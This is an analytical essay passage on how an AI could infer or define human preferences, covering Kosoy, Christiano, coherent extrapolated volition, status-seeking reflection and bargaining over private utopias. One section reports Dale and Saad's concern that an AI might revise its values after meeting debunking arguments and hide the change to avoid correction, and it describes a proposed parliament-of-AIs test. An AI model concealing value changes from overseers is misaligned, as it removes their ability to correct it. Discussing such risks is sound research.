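A sensible explanation has to describe what Anna does and also identify which parts of it are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer than one that only describes her behavior. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which all her desires are reversed and she reliably chooses what is worst by her own standards. If Anna puts a weight of 1/8 on strangers' good in the sensible explanation, then in the reversed one she wants to harm both them and herself and keeps failing.

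This result depends on the programming language used to measure the length of a description, and we could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of Anna is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined satisfactorily. But anyone who designed a language to give the right answer would already need to know that answer.

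### Does Kosoy's definition escape?

Kosoy presented her approach as opposed to Armstrong's view that we can't deduce preferences from behaviour alone. It does avoid the silly explanations, because it scores goals instead of looking for the shortest combination of goal and planner. A goal scores lower the longer it is, and higher the harder it would be to achieve as well as the person does.

Suppose Anna's whole policy takes a million bits to describe. An ordinary mixture of wants (comfort, friends, some concern for strangers) takes 1,000 bits, and the shortest program that satisfies those wants as well as she does takes 400,000. The table uses these invented figures and leaves out her beliefs.

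| Explanation of Anna's behaviour | Length of goal and planner together | Kosoy's g |
|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | 1,000,000 | About 0 |
| She wants to do exactly what she does | 1,000,000 | About 0 |
| She wants to do anything else and always fails | 1,000,000 | About −1,000,000 |
| She wants an ordinary mixture of things and makes some mistakes | 1,100,000 | 399,000 |
| She wants the opposite of that mixture and always fails | 1,100,000 | About −1,000 |

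A search for the shortest explanation would return one of the first three. Kosoy's measure ranks the ordinary one first by a wide margin. The reversed goal scores poorly because almost any short program would achieve it at least as well as Anna does.

Kosoy's definition is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about people's goals or planners, which it can't derive from observation. The definition makes such an assumption, that people's goals are the things they are unusually good at achieving. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, so we must already share some assumptions of this kind. One of them is probably that people are better than chance at getting what they want.

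But the definition can mislead us about people who are skilled at something they would rather not do. Caplan's drinker may be good at finding whiskey and hiding it from his wife. Under the definition, this skill would count as evidence that he wants whiskey, which is what Caplan thinks. Alexander would point to the evenings when the man pours the bottle down the sink. Those evenings need explaining too, and they might be attributed to a more complicated goal or treated as mistakes. The choice depends on how many bits each explanation needs, and it is hard to see why that should decide whether he is an addict or a man who likes whiskey.

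"Rational" could also mean more than one thing. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), something counts as an "as-if agent" only relative to a chosen theory of rationality. Kosoy's agent tries to maximize expected utility, while agents in that paper's theory try to maximize the probability of a particular event. Someone who always keeps her promises may look very rational under one theory and confused under another. So "most like a rational agent" has a definite meaning only after we choose a theory.

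### What else would we need to know?

In papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly accept that behaviour alone is not enough to identify preferences, and look for assumptions or further observations that would make it enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a result from van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that we can recover rewards exactly if we know one policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. For example, if we knew that staying at home was always worth exactly zero to Anna, we could measure everything else against it. But we would have to learn this from something other than her choices, and what she says about it might again be a signal. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that rewards have a simple structure. Its assumptions about sparsity and rank roughly mean that most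 things carry no reward or that a few underlying factors explain the rewards.

People may also behave badly by their own standards because they are still learning. Someone new to a city may give to a useless charity for a year before she finds a good one. An observer who assumed that she always chose well would think she wanted to support the useless one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer could infer such a person's goal by watching her. They consider learners whose average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, and learners who gradually come to choose better options with higher probability. They prove that some methods of inference work in these settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

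This helps with honest beginners, but less with biases that people never outgrow. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies such biases in users of AI systems. Confirmation bias, for example, can make people learn more from good news than from bad. Suppose Ben raises his opinion of an assistant by 2 points after each good answer because he gives good news double weight. Carol also raises hers by 2 points, but because good answers really are worth twice as much to her. Someone watching them couldn't tell them apart. The paper proves that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another environment with rescaled rewards, however long we watch. To distinguish them, we have to intervene, for example by changing the rewards and seeing how each user responds.

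Hiding Anna's choice from other people is also an intervention, because it changes the reputation she can earn by giving but not the stranger's gain. The experiments on anonymous giving did this for thousands of people, which is why we can learn more about w from them than from any amount of public generosity. We still have to assume that the participants understood the game, believed the promise of anonymity and chose reasonably well.

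### Precise, unique, computable and worth obeying

A definition of someone's preferences can be precise without being unique, computable or worth obeying. It is precise if it leaves no doubt about what counts as a correct answer. It is unique if only one answer is correct, apart from harmless changes such as doubling every number on a preference scale. It is computable if a machine could work out the answer, and worth obeying if we would have good reason to want a machine to act on that answer. "A number whose square is 9" is precise but not unique, since both 3 and −3 qualify. "Anna wants whatever comes first in the alphabet" is precise, unique and easy to compute, but not worth obeying.

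Kosoy's measure is precise once we choose a programming language and a theory of rationality. It would be just as precise if everyone always lied about morality, so a machine can still have an exact target even if people's moral talk is unreliable. Her larger plan for building an AI that finds its user, works out the user's goal and pursues it is still informal, as she says.

A bigger problem is that more than one utility function may fit the same agent. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considered an ideal agent who always acts in the best way for her goal and beliefs. Kosoy conjectured that any two utility functions that fit such an agent would agree near every possible outcome, apart from a change of scale and zero point. A reader asked whether one could, without changing how the agent acts, change the value of an outcome she always avoids. In Go, for example, making a strange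 board position slightly worse than an ordinary loss shouldn't change the winning strategy. Kosoy called this a "good catch" and said the conjecture was obviously false as stated, though other versions might be true.

This matters in practice because a powerful AI could bring about things that no one has ever been able to choose. We may learn very little from Anna's behaviour about whether she would like to live for a thousand years or merge her mind with her sister's. Two utility functions could both fit everything she has ever done and everything she could do, yet imply completely different actions for the AI.

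Earlier, another commenter had complained that Kosoy's approach didn't show that we can infer a person's utility function from her actions. Kosoy answered that we may not need to. The aim is to serve the person's goal, whatever it is, and if two candidate goals lead to nearly the same actions, it makes little difference which is right. That is a good answer where the candidates lead to the same action. Whether the weight is 1/10 or 1/6, the machine should not give away 10 units of Anna's money to bring a stranger 30. But if the gift would bring the stranger 80, the machine should make it only if the weight is 1/6. On a larger scale, such differences could affect most of what the machine does.

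Kosoy also points out a difficulty in using the definition to help people. We can presumably infer a person's utility function almost perfectly only if they pursue it almost perfectly, which leaves little for a machine to improve. A machine could do much more for someone who makes many mistakes, but its errors about what they want might cancel out the benefit. Kosoy suggests giving the machine an advantage that doesn't depend on correcting the person's mistakes, such as more ways to act, better information or faster computers. Kosoy thinks the remaining ambiguity can probably be settled arbitrarily or by a cautious method. A cautious method seems safer, since the choice between the two weights could matter a lot to strangers or to Anna.

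No program can find the shortest description of every utility function, so no machine could calculate Kosoy's scores exactly. *PreDCA* proposes that an AI make increasingly well-informed guesses, much as we can estimate how likely a mathematical statement is to be true before anyone has proved it. An uncomputable definition can still be a useful target, but only if the guesses aren't consistently wrong in one direction. For example, if selfish goals are easier for a machine to describe, it might overestimate how selfish people are for as long as its search continues.

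A perfect calculation could also give an answer that isn't worth following. One commenter compared two goals that a typical person might have. The first is human happiness, measured by certain chemicals in the brain. The second is happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser, which excludes keeping brains in vats and flooding them with those chemicals. The second probably takes longer to describe, but a typical person's life promotes both about equally well, since none of us can put everyone's brain in a vat. The formula would therefore favour the first, and a machine powerful enough to build the vats might build them. A definition based on what people would want after ideal reflection is meant to avoid this.

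The same argument applies to moral talk. Suppose a purely selfish goal for Anna takes 100 bits to describe and one that includes strangers takes 110. To make up for the extra 10 bits, matching her by chance must be about a thousand times harder under the second goal than under the first. If she has had few chances to help strangers in private, the formula will assign a higher probability to the selfish goal, even if she would have helped them whenever she could. Her complete policy would include what she would have done, but an observer who has only her actual choices would miss it.

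Another problem is that Kosoy's physical theory could at first represent only utility functions that satisfy what she calls the monotonicity principle. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, this makes death the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of the agent can never make things worse. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters. Yet people can imagine lives and worlds so bad that nonexistence would be better. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* lists several possible responses, including that people don't reason as the theory requires, that the mathematics is wrong, and that we should accept the strange result. Kosoy has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory. Until that solution is secure, the best-scoring goal within the theory could leave out the wish to prevent extreme suffering, which is one of the strongest people have.

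Kosoy answers the general objection that people are too inconsistent to have utility functions by comparing a person's utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which isn't precisely defined either, because it is unclear exactly which particles belong to the sun. Astronomers still use it without trouble. She adds that when we ask whether an AI is good or safe, we already assume that our values are more or less definite enough to judge it by. She thinks that if a person turns out to contain several agents, they may cooperate well enough to act as one, and if they don't, the theory may need extending.

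The comparison works if the uncertainty is small relative to what we need to know. An error of a few metres in the sun's centre makes no difference to the Earth's orbit. We don't yet know whether the uncertainty about people's values is that small. It surely is for some questions, such as whether people want to breathe. But in the simple gift example, a person's concern for strangers could be anywhere from 1/15 to 1/3, a fivefold range.

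A definition must also say when to measure a person's preferences. Ruth, the politician whose wish to help the homeless vanished after she won, would have one utility function during the campaign and another in office. Kosoy's plan uses the person as she was before the AI began to influence her, so that the AI gains nothing by changing her into someone easier to please. But whoever decides when to switch on the AI would also determine whether it uses Ruth's preferences as a candidate or as mayor.

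## Would ideal reflection strip out the signalling?

We could define Anna's preferences as what she would want after learning more and reflecting in good conditions, rather than as the goal that best explains what she does. On this definition, she can be mistaken about her own values, and she can fail to live up to them for years and still have them. But her moral ideals become important again, because people use the ideals they already hold when they reflect. If Anna adopted some of hers to impress her friends, reflection might remove them or build on them.

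### An adviser who knows everything

Several philosophers define what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, by what a better-informed version of her would advise. Peter Railton's example, from his essay "Moral Realism" (1986), is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. "Lonnie-Plus", a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his body and situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. On Railton's account, clear liquids are therefore in Lonnie's interest, even though he craves milk.

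Lonnie-Plus is advising Lonnie, not choosing for himself. Michael Smith, who defended a similar theory of reasons in *The Moral Problem* (1994), illustrated the difference with the example of a man who has just lost badly at squash. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But this man is so angry that he might hit the winner with his racket, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. David Lewis proposed a related test in 1989. He held that something is a value if we would want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as possible.

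Smith expected fully rational people to agree about what anyone should do in a given situation. If he is right, Anna's friends don't affect her idealised preferences, because she would have reached the same ones among people who despised charity. Lewis allowed that people unlike us might value different things, so under his test her friends could still affect her idealised preferences.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) think human values are too complex to specify directly, so in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* they recommend theories of this kind as a promising basis for machine ethics. Some people already use an ideal adviser in everyday life. In a passage Dai quoted in "Morality is Scary", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes consulting a "ghost" version of himself that can go anywhere, has unlimited patience and sees other people's lives vividly. But such vividness can change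 what a person chooses. If Anna felt every stranger's hunger as sharply as her own, she would probably give more, even if her present talk about charity is only for show.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could know what every possible life is like. Some experiences depend on not knowing other lives, such as those of an Amish woman who has only ever lived one way. An adviser who remembers being a film star can't experience that life as she does. Making the adviser forget each life before trying the next doesn't help much, because she has to remember them all to compare them. Sobel also worried that someone used to a perfect life might look at ours as we would look at life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

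Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that taking in so much information would change a person deeply. Anna might reasonably ask why she should obey someone with a different character just because that person used to be her. How people react to facts also depends on their personalities, so we would have to decide which of Anna's traits Anna-Plus keeps, including her wish for admiration. Railton's procedure removes ignorance and bad reasoning, but wanting to be admired is neither, so Anna-Plus might want admiration as much as Anna does.

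### What everyone would want

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes people turned out to share and leave alone the matters they still disagreed on.

The procedure doesn't require the AI to believe what people say. If Anna is lying when she says she wishes she were more generous, she has no such wish for the AI to extrapolate. The procedure could also correct some self-deception. In one illustration, someone campaigns against green shoes and believes he does it out of goodness. If he could read a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he might give up the campaign.

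The extrapolation may not have a single result. One early critic pointed out that your mood when you first hear an argument can affect whether you come to trust it. Suppose Anna reads a moving book about famine on a day when she feels guilty, and it leads her to ten other books. On a cheerful day she might have put it down. Small differences like this could grow over centuries of simulated thought. People may also end up disagreeing much more than they do now, as Carlsmith suspects, which would leave the AI with few shared wishes to act on.

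A defender of the idea accepted that the outcome might be chaotic, but didn't think this made the idea useless. He imagined a thousand copies of Christiano living together comfortably and discussing what to do with the universe until a large majority agreed on a plan. Slightly different versions of the experiment might produce different plans, but he would be happy with one picked at random. That is a good answer if nearly all the possible plans are good, which anyone who distrusts moral reflection would dispute.

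### A goal defined by a long deliberation

Yudkowsky described his proposal in words that people could interpret in many ways. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state a goal of this kind exactly. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains the term as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of writing them down.

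Christiano defines the AI's goal as whatever a particular person would eventually decide on if she could think for as long as she liked. The definition has three parts: a precise computer model of her brain, a simulated environment where she can think with the help of powerful computers, and a rule for reading off her final answer. That answer might be a complete list of values, or just a number that the AI has to make as high as possible.

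Once someone has written down the model, the environment and the rule, the answer is fixed. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody can count these primes, since writing the limit in binary would take about 10^30 digits, but only one answer is correct. Mathematicians know roughly what it is, because about one in every 10^30 whole numbers below the limit is prime.

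An AI could similarly form opinions about the deliberation without running it. It could be almost certain that the simulated person would not want everyone dead, but much less certain how much she would want to spend on art. It could learn more by studying people or asking them questions. An AI would have to estimate Kosoy's scores too. But Christiano's definition refers to what someone would conclude, so a goal she has never pursued can still be the right answer.

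Christiano thought his proposal might be the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without further restrictions, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI. In *Indirect decision theory*, he considers having the AI maximise how good its actions would seem after such reflection, instead of how good the resulting world would seem. He doesn't settle whether that would be a satisfactory substitute.

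*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that any mathematical model of a brain will be imperfect. The goal would still be precise, but it would be the considered opinion of someone slightly different from Anna, and small differences could matter after a very long deliberation. Other readers worried that an AI might use up the resources of the universe trying to predict the answer. If the simulated people tried to predict the AI in turn, it might also gain some influence over the answer and nudge them towards a goal that was easy to achieve. Christiano's supporters suggested giving the simulation no information from outside, at least until the people in it understood the danger.

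Another critic pointed out that we can describe ways for the deliberation to go wrong, such as social pressure that gradually warps the people deliberating. If we would reject the answer in that case, our values can't just be whatever the procedure produces. We must be judging the answer by some other standard, even if we can't state it.

### What happens to an ideal adopted for status

Suppose Anna believes that everyone has a duty to give a tenth of their income to the poor. She took up this ideal because her friends admire it, and she has never thought much about the reasons for it.

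Reflection may lead Anna to drop the ideal. Dale and Saad describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she was given a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. If Anna could see her own motives clearly, she might think of her friends' approval as being like that pill, since they would have approved of the ideal whether or not it was right.

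But desires don't depend on evidence the way beliefs do. If you found out that a pill had made you like coffee, you wouldn't have to stop liking it. Anna could stop believing in a duty to give a tenth and still want the poor to eat. Her selfish values have suspicious origins too. Dale and Saad cite an argument by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) that evolutionary explanations undermine egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone. If Anna were persuaded by it, reflection would make her less selfish, and her moral talk would describe her values more accurately.

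Or she may keep the ideal because she agrees with it after thinking it over. Under Lewis's test, Anna's concern for the poor would count as a value if she wanted to have it after imagining hunger as fully as possible. Yudkowsky's procedure gives even more weight to ideals like hers, because it is based on what people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be. But what Anna endorses depends on what she is like when she starts reflecting. Ruth would have endorsed her concern for the homeless during the campaign, but perhaps not as mayor.

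Reflection may itself be a status game, as Kosoy thinks it is among philosophers. If so, its result depends on the audience. To see how much, consider a simple invented model in which Anna starts by giving strangers' good a weight, w, of 0.1. In each round of reflection, she moves w a tenth of the way towards the weight that would most impress her audience.

| Anna's audience | w at the start | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
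|---|---|---|---|
| People who admire valuing strangers equally (w = 1) | 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| People who despise charity (w = 0) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Copies of Anna who admire her as she is | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Copies of Anna who admire a w 0.05 above their own | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With either of the first two audiences, the more time Anna has to reflect, the less the result is her own. With the last audience, she never settles. Her w reaches 1 after 180 rounds and keeps rising, much as the moral communities Dai describes drift into extremes. The model leaves out the effect of good arguments, which might move all four groups in the same direction. Nobody knows how strong that effect would be over centuries.

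Isolation might not solve the problem either. If Byrnes is right that people feel pride when they merely imagine someone's approval, Anna would still imagine an audience when she was alone. Railton's adviser may still want to be impressive, even with nobody to impress. In Yudkowsky's procedure, everyone grows up together, so other people are present by design. In Christiano's, whoever writes the simulation decides who is in it, and could affect how much Anna ends up caring about strangers without telling her what to think.

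### When everyone has an AI adviser

Dai worries that a version of this could happen outside a simulation. In his exchange with Kosoy, he asked what will happen when everyone uses AI advisers to play status games, including moral philosophy. At present, Anna's friends can raise their standards only as fast as they can think of new arguments, which takes time and skill. With good advisers, each of them could have a persuasive case for a stricter rule within hours.

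Another participant in the discussion expected people to improve their morals over time if they stayed free to change their minds and could consult an AI. Dai replied that some people would ask the AI to make them more moral, and would partly mean that they wanted fewer doubts about their existing beliefs. An AI that complied would end their reflection. Elsewhere he suggested that many people may be playing status games that make them want to fix their moral views permanently.

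Kosoy answered that if values do come from a long process of reflection, an AI that disrupts the process or doesn't help it enough has already failed its user. Kosoy concluded that we should study the problem with one user first, because differences between people's moralities are not its main source. Dai thought this was reasonable.

Kosoy is right about the person who wants fewer doubts. Even if Anna were the only person alive, an AI would have to decide whether to remove her doubts on request or protect her ability to think again. But the contest between Anna and her friends is harder to treat as a problem about one person. Suppose that whoever makes the most demanding moral claim in a group of ten gains 9 units of status and the others lose 1 each. Each of them has a reason to use an adviser. If they all do, nobody gains on average, but the group may end up with a rule that none of them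 would have chosen, even though each adviser gave its user the best help it could at every step. Kosoy could reply that a good adviser would look further ahead and see that its user would rather avoid the contest, but no adviser could stop the contest without the others' cooperation.

Dai hopes that researchers will work out what makes philosophical reasoning reliable, and build AI that encourages people to reflect or makes them better at it.

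### Could an AI reason its way out of human values?

An AI might also do some of the reflecting itself. The signalling hypothesis resembles what philosophers call an evolutionary debunking argument. The premises of such an argument are that natural selection shaped our values and that it doesn't track moral truth, and the conclusion is that those values are unjustified. Some of these arguments are about particular values, such as retribution or a preference for our own species. Others, including well-known ones by Richard Joyce and Sharon Street (both 2006), cover morality as a whole.

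Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments could lead a capable AI to revise its values drastically, whether or not the arguments are sound. An AI that never encountered them in training might change its values when it encountered them later, and might hide the change if it expected people to correct it. Keeping the arguments from it probably wouldn't work, because their premises are scattered through huge amounts of text. Worse, an AI that noticed the gap might infer that people had hidden the arguments because they were good.

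Teaching an AI which debunking arguments to accept has its own risks. It might rightly learn to reject prejudices that come from tribal instincts, then reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. If accepting an argument can change its values, it might look for arguments that would make its values easier to satisfy. It might also notice that people chose its values, and decide that this origin is no more trustworthy than evolution.

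Dale and Saad think an AI should give these debunking arguments some weight. If it is supposed to do what people want, and people want their values to take account of the evidence, it has to consider where those values came from. But they think it should err on the side of changing too little, because accepting a bad argument could make a safe AI dangerous, and accepting a good one wouldn't fix an AI that was already dangerous.

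They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs instead of a single one. Its members would differ in their training or instructions, and it could act only if most or all of them agreed. Suppose a bad argument has a one in ten chance of persuading any given member. If three members decide independently and all have to agree, the argument succeeds only one time in a thousand. If they tend to make the same mistakes, it may succeed nearly one time in ten.

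Dale and Saad propose a test in which experimenters tell three copies of GPT-4 to act as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral rules and a defender of common sense, then show them invented evidence that evolution alone explains our belief that early death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. One vote against would stop the killing. Dale and Saad don't report having run the test, and three copies of one model may not think very differently from one another.

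The parliament also depends on inaction being safer than action, which its proponents admit is false in combat or on a motorway. If the members debate, they may collude or talk one another into the same error. For someone with Anna's ideals, the main attraction is that an AI persuaded that human morality is "just signalling" couldn't act on that belief alone. But the parliament doesn't settle whether her ideals are really hers.

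### Starting from evolution instead

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes starting from evolved preferences instead of coherent extrapolated volition, which its author finds too vague. He notes that Yudkowsky reportedly considered the idea obsolete soon after publishing it. He would tell AI systems that "human values" are the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have, and ask them to find out what those are. These include both what people want for themselves and their relatives, such as all the money in the town's banks, and the compromises that let people live together, such as leaving that money where it is.

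These values rank some outcomes but not others. Almost everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't kill all humans, but people disagree about how to balance individual rights against group unity. Many different utility functions therefore fit human values, and the author would accept any of them. He admits that evolutionary psychology is far from mature and that much of it consists of plausible but untested stories.

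The proposal still faces the problem of sincerity, even though it doesn't rely on what Anna says about herself. An AI would need to know which of the rival accounts of how morality evolved is right before it could help her.

One critic objected that evolved values conflict with one another and include a desire for dominance, which nobody should want to copy into an AI. The author agreed that an AI shouldn't have human drives. He wants it to serve the values that nearly everyone shares, and his definition gives no guidance where people disagree. The critic also thought that evolution would favour loyalty to one's own tribe, since concern for all humanity is recent and unusual. The author replied that this was true on the savannah, but that in a connected world of eight billion people, some with nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. That may be good advice,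 but it is based on reasoning about our situation rather than on a description of what people evolved to want.

Another reader said the proposal was a continuation of Yudkowsky's idea, not an alternative to it. The author largely accepted this. Some evolved preferences no longer suit the modern world, such as a love of sugar and fat that now gives people diabetes. For these, he would have the AI discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster, though perhaps without taking this process to its limit. The wish for approval may be another such preference, since it evolved among people who knew one another and people now seek approval from audiences of millions.

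## What outcome follows if most preferences are largely selfish?

If the signalling hypothesis is mostly true, an AI that satisfied each person's correctly specified preferences would serve people who want a lot for themselves and their families and very little for strangers. Kosoy expects nearly everyone to find the result acceptable, while Dai fears it would waste most of the future's potential.

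### A private utopia for everyone

In Kosoy's minimum outcome, the AI builds each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person likes. The AI can create any number of new people to live there, and groups who agree on what they want can share a utopia. Nobody may simulate an existing person without that person's consent. She thinks this is close to the best outcome from each person's point of view, because people care little about what happens far from them.

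Dai replied that people spend a huge part of their lives competing for status, so he wasn't sure how isolated utopias would work. The AI could create admirers for each person. Kosoy guessed, without much confidence, that her own utopia would give her high status and an important role in interesting events. But Anna may want the admiration of the friends she already has, and they may all want to be the most admired in the group.

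Dai also worried that people would fill their utopias with victims. The consent rule would stop Anna from tormenting a copy of her enemy, but Kosoy conceded that people could create low-status characters to lord it over. Only people alive when the AI starts would have a say in Kosoy's scheme, so the characters' only protection would be those people's concern for them.

Some people want others to be worse off, so their w in the formula U = S + w × O is negative. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes games in which people show they are willing to harm others even when this also harms themselves. In one, the "joy of destruction" game, players can destroy each other's money. Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh reported in 2009 that when victims couldn't tell who was responsible, players destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of decisions.

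Dai asked why the AI would respect the consent rule if a large group wanted to punish someone. Kosoy hopes the consent rule will follow from the way the AI bargains on people's behalf. Suppose 100 people will all die unless they reach an agreement. Each scores death as 0 and a good life as 1. Ninety-nine of them hate the hundredth, Xavier. If the AI punished him, they would each score 1.1 and he would score 0.01. John Nash's bargaining rule maximises the product of everyone's gains. If the AI can choose the probability of punishment, this rule sets it at 90 per cent, which gives Xavier an expected score of 0.11. A rule by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky instead gives everyone the same share of their best possible score. It cuts the chance of punishment to about 8 per cent, and each person gets about 92 per cent of their best score.

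To remove the remaining risk, Kosoy proposed two rounds of bargaining. In the first, the AI treats people's wishes about one another's experiences as if they had already come true, so Xavier's enemies gain nothing by having it punish him. In the second, it considers their real wishes, but nobody can end up worse off than after the first. Anna and Ben, for example, can each agree to give up something in their own utopia that matters little to them but disgusts the other. Another participant pointed out that an enemy might ask to experience Xavier's suffering firsthand, which would put a copy of Xavier inside the enemy's own experience. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic that a later version could prevent this.

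Bargaining also gives people a reason to lie about what they want. Kosoy suggested giving everyone an AI lawyer, so that nobody would lose out by being a poor negotiator. Dai answered that the lawyers would gain by claiming that tolerable outcomes were worse than death, and that if enough of them did this, there would be no agreement. Kosoy agreed that her solution wasn't very satisfactory. If people already exaggerate their moral views to win a little approval, they will presumably also exaggerate them to get a larger share of the universe.

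Dai's last complaint was that private utopias would, he guessed, be only about midway between extinction and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. For example, if extinction has a value of 1 and the best future has a value of 10^20, private utopias have a value of 10^10. That is ten billion times as good as extinction but only a ten-billionth as good as the best future. A utilitarian, who cares about the total amount of good, would find this nearly as disappointing as extinction.

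Kosoy replied that she isn't a utilitarian and that perhaps nobody honestly is. If the signalling hypothesis is true, most people would get almost everything they want from a private utopia, and very few of them would mind the missing 10^20. Dai isn't a utilitarian either, but he thinks he might turn out to be one after more reflection, and by then the resources would already belong to other people.

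### Do selfish wants run out?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, predicts that people will use aligned AI mainly to increase their own consumption. He cites 2019 figures in which a typical American household spent 3.1 per cent of its money on gifts and charity. Aligned AI would make people much richer, but people today are many times richer than their ancestors and still spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. He doubts the market will correct this, because few people would buy an AI that worked for all of humanity when they could buy one that worked for them.

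Barnett doesn't think selfishness is always bad. If everyone is rich, it may not matter whether they spend their money on themselves or on one another. He is more concerned about those who have no money to spend. Most people, for example, dislike animal suffering but eat meat anyway. If AI systems turn out to be capable of suffering, and if suffering makes them more productive or cheaper to train, he expects people to accept their suffering too.

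Dai suspected that selfish wants would be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone was much richer, and that most spending would then go to moral wants, which can always use more resources. Suppose Anna gets √x units of satisfaction from spending x dollars on herself and 0.0005 units from each dollar she gives to strangers. She gets the most satisfaction by spending her first million dollars on herself and giving away the rest. She therefore gives nothing on an income of $50,000, 90 per cent on $10 million and 99.9 per cent on a billion, although her preferences haven't changed. If most people are like this, we can infer very little from Barnett's 3.1 per cent about how they would use a galaxy.

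But Anna may also have selfish wants that never run out. Suppose each dollar she spends on making happy copies of herself is worth 0.001 units to her. She will then spend $250,000 on ordinary comforts and everything else on copies, however rich she is. Status may be even harder to satisfy, because there is only one highest position no matter how much wealth there is. Dai's point about status therefore partly conflicts with his hope that selfish wants will run out.

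Dai admitted that he might be failing to imagine what people would want, and Barnett thought the question was still open. Carlsmith says the idea that selfish and partial values will "saturate" is a convenient empirical hypothesis that still needs a defence. It is also uncertain whether people's moral wants keep growing. For example, Anna might want nobody to starve, but lose interest in strangers once everyone has enough to eat.

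### Voting for what you won't do alone

Even if selfish wants are unlimited, people might agree to spend most of their resources on others. Paul Christiano points out that people who care very little about strangers can have a good reason to support a tax that helps those strangers.

Suppose Anna is one of 1,000 donors, each of whom values a stranger's good at 0.001 times their own. A dollar does a poor person 100 times as much good as it does a donor. If Anna alone gives a dollar, she loses 1 unit and values the good it does at 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so she keeps her money. But if a scheme binds all 1,000 donors to give a dollar each, it does 100,000 units of good, which is worth 100 to her. Her own dollar is a loss of 1, and the other donors' losses count for about 1 more, so she is about 98 units better off by her own standards, as is every other donor.

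Acting alone, Anna would give only if a dollar did a stranger more than 1,000 times as much good as it did her. She would vote for the scheme if a dollar did a stranger just over twice as much good. Anywhere between those two ratios, she can give nothing and still sincerely say that everyone ought to give. Her words and her actions fit the same small w, though an observer who sees only her spending may take her for a hypocrite.

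Christiano calls helping the poor in this situation a moral public good, because everyone who cares about the poor benefits from the result whether or not they paid for it. The argument depends on the numbers chosen. In his example, 1,000 nobles each care about themselves as much as about a million peasants put together, and money is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. A reader redid the calculation with a dollar worth only 100 times as much to a peasant. Each noble then got back only $0.10 of value for every dollar he paid, so all of them would vote against the scheme.

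In *Paradoxes of Egalitarianism*, the philosopher Jeffrey Paul describes a similar argument by Cohen that rich people who favour equality aren't hypocrites if private gifts can't achieve the equality they want. For example, someone who wants everyone to have the same amount of property wouldn't achieve that by giving away all of his own. The argument is a weaker defence of someone who says she wants to relieve poverty, because her gift could help one person even if nobody else gave.

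Many people also give small amounts, which the simple calculation doesn't explain. Christiano thinks they see themselves as contributing their part to a joint project, much as they might help pay for a local park. Salonia (2024) studies people who choose an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. In *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, he warns that anyone who assumes these people care only about consequences can misjudge their values from their choices. If Anna reasons this way and gives a dollar, an observer who makes that assumption will conclude that her w is at least 0.01, ten times its real value.

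### Dividing up the galaxies

*Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies Christiano's argument to a future in which people own resources in distant galaxies. Its example has 10 billion people with $100 trillion between them. They can buy ordinary comforts, simulations of themselves, or something everybody values a little, such as new civilisations of happy people. Each person values a dollar spent on simulations of himself 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

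| | Comforts | Simulations of the owners | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone has an equal share, without an agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone has an equal share, with a binding agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

With a binding agreement, each dollar Anna contributes brings 10 billion dollars to the shared good, so that dollar is worth twice as much to her as one spent on simulations. If many people can make such agreements, what they want in common may matter more than how much weight they give strangers, so long as that weight isn't zero. Forethought warns that they might agree on something worthless or cruel, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

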